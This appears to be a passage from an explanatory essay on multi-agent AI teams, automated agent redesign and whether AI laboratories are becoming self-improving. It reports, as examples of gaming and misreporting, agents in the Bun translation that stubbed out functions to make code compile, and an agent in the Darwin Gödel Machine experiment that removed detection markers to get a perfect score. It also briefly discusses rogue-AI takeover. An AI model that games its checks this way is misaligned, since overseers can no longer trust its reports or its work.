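Now suppose three agents do every step independently and the majority decides. A step goes wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, so the chance of getting it right is

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 99.97%

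and the chance of getting all 1,000 right is about 74%. The team uses three times as much computing as one agent. To do as well alone, an agent would have to make about 34 times fewer mistakes.

This only works if the task divides into small steps and the agents vote on each one. If three agents worked through all 1,000 steps separately and voted only on the final result, all three results would almost certainly be wrong.

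The agents' mistakes also have to be independent, like those of human voters. Suppose one of the 1,000 steps is so misleading that each agent gets it wrong 90% of the time. The majority will get that step wrong about 97% of the time, and the chance of finishing falls from 74% to about 2%. Copies of one model are especially likely to make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data.

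### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried voting on a much longer task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. In earlier experiments, language models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed with more.

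A majority of three would not have been enough for this job. At 99% accuracy per agent, it would still get about 312 moves wrong. The system that Meyerson and colleagues built, MAKER, instead keeps asking for the next move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong agents agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of choosing the right move is

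1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99%, the formula gives these results for the whole puzzle:

| Required lead, k | Expected wrong moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote added to the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99, so a few more votes can offset the added risk of error in a vastly longer job.

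Each agent in MAKER saw only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks. It returned one move and the new position, which the system passed to the next agent. MAKER threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. When an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, made every move correctly. One move took 18 votes because several agents made the same mistake.

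Here an organisation did what none of its members could do alone, but the puzzle was an unusually convenient test. A few lines of ordinary code solve it perfectly, and three short lists fully describe the position of the disks, so an agent doesn't need to have seen the earlier moves. Most importantly, every agent had the strategy in its instructions, so none had to discover how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues distinguished insight from execution and wrote that they had tested only execution.

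In a preliminary experiment, agents decided for themselves how to break up a multiplication. With enough votes on each decision, the team multiplied five-digit numbers without mistakes. But people worked out how to divide up multiplication long ago, and the model's training data presumably included their methods. Nobody has shown that voting helps agents find a way to divide a problem that looked indivisible.

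### Teams and single agents on the same budget

When several agents beat one, the extra computing may be all that helped. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to rule this out. They compared single agents with four team designs on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total number of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps to itself. The success rates for a lead agent with workers show how much the task matters:

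| Task | One agent | Lead agent with workers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Working at a command line | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One worker can read news about regulation, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the likely effects on its operations, before a lead agent combines the findings. Agents can't usefully split up the work of making a stone wall in the video game Minecraft. A single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although any agent could see both at once, and used up its budget on messages.

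Results depended more on the task than on the team design. All four designs outperformed a single agent by at least 57% in financial analysis and did at least 39% worse in Minecraft. Teams that debated did somewhat better than teams with a lead agent on office tasks and web searches. On average across all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

Kim and colleagues also used their data to predict which design would be best. Using a team tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A formula that included the single agent's success rate and other features of the task picked the best design in 87% of held-back cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. Malone's proposed software for designing organisations would need predictions of this kind. But the held-back cases came from the same six sets of tasks, and the formula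 explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work.

The software and command-line results are less certain than the others because they come from only 20 problems for each combination of model and design. Kim and colleagues also estimated that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, so matching the number of steps may have favoured the teams.

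On the financial tasks, OpenAI's models averaged about 47% working alone, while Google's and Anthropic's averaged 28%. With a lead agent and workers, Anthropic's reached 64% and Google's 74%. These company figures don't quite fit the overall average in the table, so their exact size is doubtful. Still, organising the weaker models into teams seems to have raised scores on these tasks more than switching to the stronger models would have. In Minecraft, a single agent did better than a team.

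### Why one agent often wins

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to prefer a single agent. Suppose an agent reads some documents, C, and sends a colleague a message, M, about them. If Y is the right answer to a question and I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

When one agent reads documents and sends a message about them to another, the message can't contain more evidence about the answer than the documents did, and it usually contains less. One paper tested this by comparing single agents with teams on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a particular film was born. Single agents matched or beat teams when both could use the same number of tokens for thinking.

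The argument assumes that an agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. Real models fail to use some of the information in long texts, and the paper predicts that teams become competitive when this happens. MAKER is an extreme example, in which the agents did well partly because each saw so little.

Other comparisons mostly favour single agents. *PACE* (2026) pools eight studies that compared a team with a single model that was allowed several answers or given the same budget. The team did no better than the single model in 352 of 474 comparisons (74%). On average, the team scored about 4 percentage points lower, or about 3 excluding one large study. Results from the same study tend to be similar, so the 474 comparisons provide much less evidence than 474 separate experiments would.

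*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports exceptions from tests of teams on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. With similar compute, debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than repeated attempts with voting, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher. Mixture-of-agents combines answers from different models, so part of its gain may come from their combined knowledge.

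*WybeCoder* (2026) found a much larger benefit when agents had to write programs and prove them correct. Researchers with more computing available can continue an attempt or start a new one. With a single agent working step by step, it was better to start again after about 22 calls to the model, but with a team that divided the proof into smaller goals, it was better to continue until about 1,200. The team could therefore make good use of over 50 times as much computing in one attempt, using the same model. Much of the difference probably arises because software can check each part of a proof before other parts rely on it. As Amir and colleagues found with human puzzle-solvers, a group gains most when its members can recognise a right answer.

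### What Anthropic's research team cost

A company may not care whether a comparison is fair if the team can do a job that a single agent can't. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team that answers questions by searching the web. Claude Opus 4 leads the team, and Claude Sonnet 4 agents investigate different parts of the question at the same time. On an internal test, the team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. For example, it found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

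Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams of agents used about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. This helps when a single agent has no room to read more, but it is an advantage of scale, which a human firm can also get by hiring.

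The same data suggest that a better model helps more than a moderately larger token budget. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 produced a larger improvement than doubling the older model's token budget. Anthropic also advised against using teams for work whose parts depend heavily on each other, and gave most programming as an example.

The team needed a lot of management. Early lead agents started 50 workers for simple questions. One lead agent gave such vague instructions about a shortage of computer chips that two workers repeated each other's searches and a third investigated an older shortage. The engineers responded by adding explicit rules, such as using one agent to find a simple fact and more than ten for complex research. Having several workers search in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

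### How agent teams fail

Teams of AI agents are often badly organised. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in recorded runs from seven popular software frameworks for building agent teams. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about 42% of the failures came from how developers had specified tasks and roles, 37% from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from poor checking of results.

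According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not fix everything on the list, because even capable members can fail in a badly structured organisation. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the researchers also tried clearer roles and better coordination, but these were not enough either. There is therefore stronger evidence that agent teams are badly organised than that anyone knows how to organise them well.

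Some of the failures resemble those of human groups. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that estimated the chances of real events. In one case, criticism from the other agents eliminated a correct minority view, much as Air Force crews sometimes talked themselves out of the gunner's right answer. In another, the later agents in a chain produced a confident forecast without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

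Agent teams can also grow too large, as Brooks warned about human teams. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Token counts don't measure the quality of the applications, so a different team size may produce better ones.

### Sixty-four agents on one program

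Much larger teams can work if somebody manages them closely. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used up to 64 agents at a time, running on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun is a widely used program he created for running and packaging JavaScript code. Programmers had to manage its memory by hand in Zig, and their mistakes caused crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. Translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days, and the computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

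Sumner spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but freed memory that another part of the program was still using.

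The process went wrong several times. When Sumner first ran it on all the files, agents sharing one copy of the project began to undo each other's work within about two minutes. He banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four copies. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He generally fixed the process that produced bad code instead of fixing the code by hand.

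These changes to the organisation made a large difference within hours, while the model stayed the same. A human manager who wanted 64 people to adopt a new reviewing policy would probably not see the result that month.

The job was also ideal for a team. The old program defined what the new one should do, and Sumner asked for a close translation with as few changes as possible. Bun's tests made more than a million checks and worked for either language, so the agents could always check what remained to be done. When the first full attempt at compiling produced about 16,000 errors, Sumner divided the list among the agents. Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, and his team has since fixed them.

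Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had reasons to present the project favourably. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the result works. His copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a version of Bun newer than any official release, which supports Sumner's claim that the tool already uses the Rust version.

Nobody repeated the job with one agent, or with the same organisation and an older model. If the agents had done the same work one at a time, it might have taken up to 64 times as long, or nearly two years. The organisation therefore probably contributed mainly speed, although the reviewers also improved the quality. Sumner began the project to test the new model and hadn't expected it to succeed, which suggests that much of the success was due to the model.

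### Programs that redesign agents

Sumner noticed what was going wrong in his team and changed it himself. Other researchers have tried to automate that job. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Hu, Lu and Clune had a "meta agent" write the code for new agents, test them on sample problems, and record the results for use in later designs. The best of these agents beat human-designed ones on reading and mathematics problems, and some still did well on other sets of problems or with other models. But the meta agent itself never changed, so it was like Engelbart's B group without the feedback path.

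Zhang, Hu and colleagues added the feedback in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They started with a simple programming agent that had a command line and a file editor. In each round, the system picked an agent from its collection, which studied its failures and edited its own code. The system then tested the new version and added it to the collection if it could still edit programs. Weaker versions stayed too, because they sometimes led to better ones. The underlying model stayed frozen throughout.

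After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On a second programming test the score rose from 14% to 31%. The agents had given themselves better ways to view and edit files, and had learned to try several solutions and choose among them.

This is close to the experiment needed to test the organisational route, since the model stayed the same while its way of working changed, and each new way of working was used in the next round of changes. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the redesigning. It improved less, so becoming a better programmer evidently helped an agent to improve agents.

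A takeoff would still require the exponent p to be above 1. A rise from 20% to 50% can't show this, because scores on a test with a maximum of 100% have to level off however fast the agent is improving. The successor paper, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason to doubt that p is that high. It found that an agent's own test score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be, so it chose which agents to develop by their descendants' results. If an agent's skill at its tasks is only loosely connected to its skill at improving agents, getting better at the tasks will not reliably make it better at improving agents.

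It is also unclear how much of the gain from redesign comes from using teams. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used a program to improve both a single agent and a chain of agents, with the same frozen model and the same number of calls. The single agent's success rate rose by 9.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the team's 11.2, and the difference could easily be due to chance. When the team had two to three times as much computing power, both had a success rate of 73.9%.

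### When the next model arrives

Some improvements made with one model still help when the agent switches to another. The agent that Zhang and colleagues developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also outperformed the original agent when both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Clearer instructions can help any agent, whatever model it runs on. In 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent had tested a tool dozens of times and rewritten its description, and that later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

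But switching to a newer model can improve results more than redesigning the agent around an older one. Zhang and colleagues' 80 rounds of redesign raised the older model's score to 50%. In May 2025, the month they published that result, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 73% of the same kind of problems with only a command line and a file editor, the tools the original agent had started with. The two scores come from different selections of problems, so the comparison is rough, but a developer who waited for the next model would still have done better without redesigning anything.

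Both scores come from SWE-bench Verified, which Kim and colleagues also used for their software tasks and which has since proved faulty. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI also found some of the problems in leading models' training data. This affects comparisons between models most, because a newer model may have memorised more of the answers. It matters less for the redesign experiment, because the model was frozen and any answers it had memorised were the same before and after. The roughly 82 faulty problems found in the audit are also too few to account for a rise of 30 percentage points.

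Faulty tests are a bigger danger when a program does the redesigning, because it will keep whatever raises the score. Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims. A human manager can be fooled the same way, but the manager in Sumner's project read the code and noticed the empty functions.

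## AI laboratories as self-improving organisations

The agents that redesigned themselves ran on a frozen model, but an AI laboratory improves the model as well. Its researchers and their AI agents write code, run experiments and train a new model. This model then replaces the old one in the laboratory's agents, and the team uses the improved agents to develop the next model. Engelbart also wanted his programmers to use the software they built to develop its successor, but an AI laboratory's software also does part of the laboratory's thinking.

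### A loop that runs through people

Recursive improvement can run through a whole research system of people, agents, automated tests and computers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, so it doesn't need a single AI that edits its own code. The same paper adds that AI doing a growing share of the work doesn't prove that recursive improvement is under way.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test. Each system must help build the next one, and the new system must either take less work for a similar improvement or improve more with the same resources. This pattern must continue from one system to the next. Suppose a laboratory needs 1,000 units of effort, counting people, agents and computing, to improve its model by 10 points. If the next 10 points take 800 units and the 10 after that take 640, the laboratory passes. If the next 10 points take 1,500 units,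 it fails, even if it finishes sooner by hiring more people and buying more chips.

This makes the speed of recent progress hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, up from every seven months earlier. AI may have caused some of that acceleration, but the laboratories were also growing very quickly. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was. Some regarded the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

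### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence comes from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines in production software that Anthropic could trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that other programs generated.

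The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, as they would have without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, which evaluates AI models, has also questioned the use of staff surveys. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's review of part of an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

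In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude was doing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

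"Leads" is slightly misleading here, because a person still decides what the task is. The ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic used its own models to make them from internal records such as Slack messages. The models might accept an agent's confident account of what it had achieved, or miss the work a researcher did before typing the instruction.

The share of jobs led by AI can also rise because agents take on extra work. Suppose people at a laboratory do 100 jobs a month, and agents then lead 35 more that nobody would have had time for. AI now leads 26% of the jobs, although people still do everything they did before. Some of Anthropic's gains are of this kind. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 repairs that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The repairs were useful, but they didn't save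 four years of research if the company would never have spent that time on them.

Outsiders may soon be able to check such figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from other organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, total agent time had been less than total human work time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns that this doesn't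 show how many researchers the agents could replace. The total includes time that agents spend on bad ideas.

OpenAI also found that, on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

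### Better models or better working habits

One Anthropic test mostly isolates the effect of better models. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing any checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting program was, but the task stayed the same, so the improvement came mainly from the models.

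The figures from everyday work are harder to interpret. At Anthropic, code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to paste. This change was partly organisational, because it moved testing from people to the machine. But Anthropic released Claude Code, the tool that made it possible, alongside a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the timing can't show whether the new division of work or the new model mattered more. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company had also acquired much more computing power.

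A laboratory could separate the effects by giving some teams the old model and others the old way of working. Suppose it got these results:

| | Old way of working | New way of working |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 useful results a month | 12 |
| New model | 20 | 40 |

Reorganising alone adds 2 results and the new model alone adds 10, but together they add 30, so most of the gain comes from combining them. Real laboratories plausibly work like this, because running several agents at once is little use until each can work unattended for a while. Engelbart's imaginary typewriter had a similar effect, since easy copying made new ways of writing worthwhile.

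The laboratories show some signs of reinvesting their gains in better organisation. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. As agents took over the troubleshooting, fewer people came, and one team ended the sessions to work on other improvements to the system. At Anthropic, people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so Claude now also checks every proposed change. Anthropic estimated that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

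Anthropic suggested that organisations may get better at finding and fixing such bottlenecks, and that this is perhaps their most important skill. Engelbart wanted something very similar from his C group. Anthropic didn't report whether it was finding or fixing bottlenecks faster than before, which is the figure needed to support Engelbart's argument.

### Choosing what to try

Anthropic says that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals, but has some evidence that this is changing. In one project, its agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed all the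 experiments themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn during an investigation. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the investigation ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the idea from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Since the researchers had gone wrong in every case, almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of being judged better. When the test used another 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' ideas were preferred only about 20% of the time. The test is good evidence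 that newer models choose better than older ones, but it doesn't show that they choose better than people.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a test from outside the laboratories. They took the questions behind two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate allowance for experiments. The agents couldn't look up the answers, because the papers weren't online. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

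The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the research was poor. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like the original authors' own, then abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

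The agents' work fell short even though they already had some organisation. They could give work to other agents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the complaints that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. In Sumner's translation of Bun, separate reviewers had worked well because the faults they found were usually in code that another agent could correct. A reviewer is less useful when the fault is in the basic plan and nobody on the team can think of a better one.

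Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. Two questions are still a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, although they were confident in their verdicts.

It is also unclear how much of a laboratory's progress depends on research of this kind. Anthropic argued that new ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, agents that can't write a good conference paper could still speed up a laboratory a great deal. But computing time is scarce, so someone has to choose which experiments to run, and an agent that chooses badly will use up the computing budget faster than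 a person would.

### How strong the feedback has to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how much improvements in models would have to help research for progress to accelerate without extra people or computers. They measure a laboratory's knowledge by its algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new training method reaches the same ability with half the computation.

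In the growth model described earlier, acceleration requires the exponent p to be above 1. Cunningham and colleagues in effect divide p into two parts:

p = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on the model × effect of the model on research)

The direct effect is how past discoveries change the rate of new ones when the model's help stays the same. In most industries it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The part in brackets is the loop through the model, which could make up the difference. Full automation isn't enough for acceleration if ideas get harder to find too quickly. Acceleration also doesn't require full automation, since a model that does half the work might strengthen the loop enough. METR made a similar point when it criticised Anthropic's argument, saying it overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

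To put numbers on the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition so that three quantities have to multiply to more than 1.

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI. They assumed that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1.
- **The response of the model** is how much its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rises as efficiency grows. Their estimate is 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.
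- **The gain in research** is the proportional rise in research effort from each extra point. Nobody has measured this directly, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

If u is the gain in research,

1 × 6.5 × u > 1, so u > 0.15

Each extra point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

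Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the real gain. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If the engineers' output has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9%. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort to about 1.5 times its old level. But with a return to research of 1, effort has to double for efficiency to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Progress would slow down unless the laboratory added people or computers. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

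The 9% is an average, and it could hide a recent rise. If the gain per point had grown steadily from zero, the latest points would be worth about twice the average, or 18%, which is above the threshold. On the other hand, the estimate treats a fourfold increase in engineers' output as a fourfold increase in research effort, and much of that effort consists of experiments on expensive computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, then

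4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6, and 1.6^(1/16) ≈ 1.03

The average gain is then only 3% per point, and even the latest points would add only about 6% each. Staff probably also overestimated the fourfold gain. These corrections are rough, but together they make it more likely that the feedback was still too weak.

The 15% threshold could also be too low. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year but efficiency is not, the return to research is below 1, and each point has to contribute more than that.

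Even a strong enough loop might speed up progress only briefly. AI helps most where software can check the results, as in Anthropic's speed test. But if a program already runs at half its maximum possible speed, no researcher, human or artificial, can more than double its speed. A laboratory might therefore become extremely good at optimising its training programs and then have to wait for progress on parts of the work where AI helps less. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the abilities that help with AI research from those useful in the rest of the economy. Progress could accelerate only in the first, which would not produce a system far better than people in nearly every field.

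### Chips, power and data

One of Yudkowsky's objections to Engelbart was that computer tools do nothing about the hidden part of thinking. That objection no longer holds for writing programs or running well-defined experiments, because the models now do much of the thinking in both. It still holds for much of the judgement needed to choose a line of research, as the two rejected papers suggest, but a laboratory can try to build that judgement into its next model.

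His other objection assumed that a small team makes only 1% of the progress it uses. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of the share that AI research makes today. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, while the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold. Growth rates that multiply can be compared by their logarithms:

ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.5) ≈ 0.42

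Better methods therefore account for about 42% of the combined growth, and more computing for the rest. By a newer estimate, efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the share from better methods to about 60%. Both figures describe the whole industry, and any one laboratory takes many of its methods from others. If AI doubled the rate at which the industry improved its methods, overall progress would be about 42% faster by the lower estimate.

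The sum assumes that better methods help equally with or without more computing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that they don't. In the early stage of training, efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only about 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, which they use as an illustration, capability depends on efficiency A and training computing T like this:

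capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 does nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Even a brilliant automated researcher would soon stop making progress with a fixed supply of computers. But researchers may have developed methods suited to huge computers because they knew such computers were coming, and might find other methods if the supply stopped growing.

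Experiments need chips too. By one estimate, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest went on experiments. In August 2026, after signs that its new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. The computing assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models, evidently because they had plenty of experiments waiting. More agents with more ideas would add to the backlog unless they also chose better experiments.

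Laboratories may find it easier to produce their own data. Some researchers argue that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text and better practice problems for models. AI systems could help write those problems, but they can do less to secure electricity or planning permission. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

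Engelbart depended on sponsors, but an AI laboratory can sell the same models that speed up its research and use the money to buy computers it can't make itself. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model and expect its larger effects to arrive more slowly than those of better algorithms. The loop partly answers Yudkowsky, because a successful laboratory can draw on more of the outside world's progress even if it can't speed that progress up. But outbidding rivals for chips doesn't increase the world's supply, which still requires someone to build more factories.

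## How the risks of the two paths differ

A laboratory that outbids its rivals for chips gains power as well as ability, so its goals start to matter to everyone else. Benthall had a similar worry about organisations in general. He accepted the usual argument that a superintelligent AI would try to improve itself and gather resources, and could be disastrous unless its makers took care to give it friendly goals. But he thought many organisations were already more intelligent than a person and were competing for computing power in a way that threatened humanity. He thought people should worry about these organisations more than about a future AI, since some of them probably had harmful goals.

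Benthall wanted to avoid a political argument, so he didn't name any of these organisations. One commenter agreed that harmful organisations were a major threat and put the death toll in the tens of millions. But the commenter thought AI deserved special attention, because people already know about dangerous organisations and many other groups work to restrain them, while a superintelligent AI might do irreversible damage before anyone could respond.

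Benthall granted that a rogue AI could kill everybody, whereas a dominant organisation would leave some people alive. But he argued that the two dangers are connected, because an organisation that had already gathered the world's resources would be ideal for a rogue AI to take over. This is a good reason to study powerful organisations now, but a weaker reason to rank them above AI, since the worst outcome he described still depends on a rogue AI.

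### How far members can hold an organisation back

Another commenter thought Benthall's fear was exaggerated because organisations act through people, which limits how far they can pursue goals their members don't share. For example, a company would not intentionally build an AI that was hostile to the team building it. The team could build one that served only themselves, but the commenter expected most people to be too idealistic about AI's future to do that.

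This reply is strongest for plans that would obviously kill the people carrying them out. It applies less well to plans that would harm outsiders, and not at all to accidents. Members also respond to pay and promotion, which can reward actions very different from what they themselves want.

A participant in a different online discussion imagined a gym chain that gets half its revenue from people who have stopped coming. Managers want staff to spend less time on calls, so the staff add an automated phone menu. Managers also track cancellations, so the staff undo any menu change that increases them. After many rounds, customers who want to cancel have to get through a baffling menu that nobody designed. Someone objected that an unscrupulous manager could have designed it on purpose. That's true, but the example only has to show that an organisation can treat people badly without any member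 intending to.

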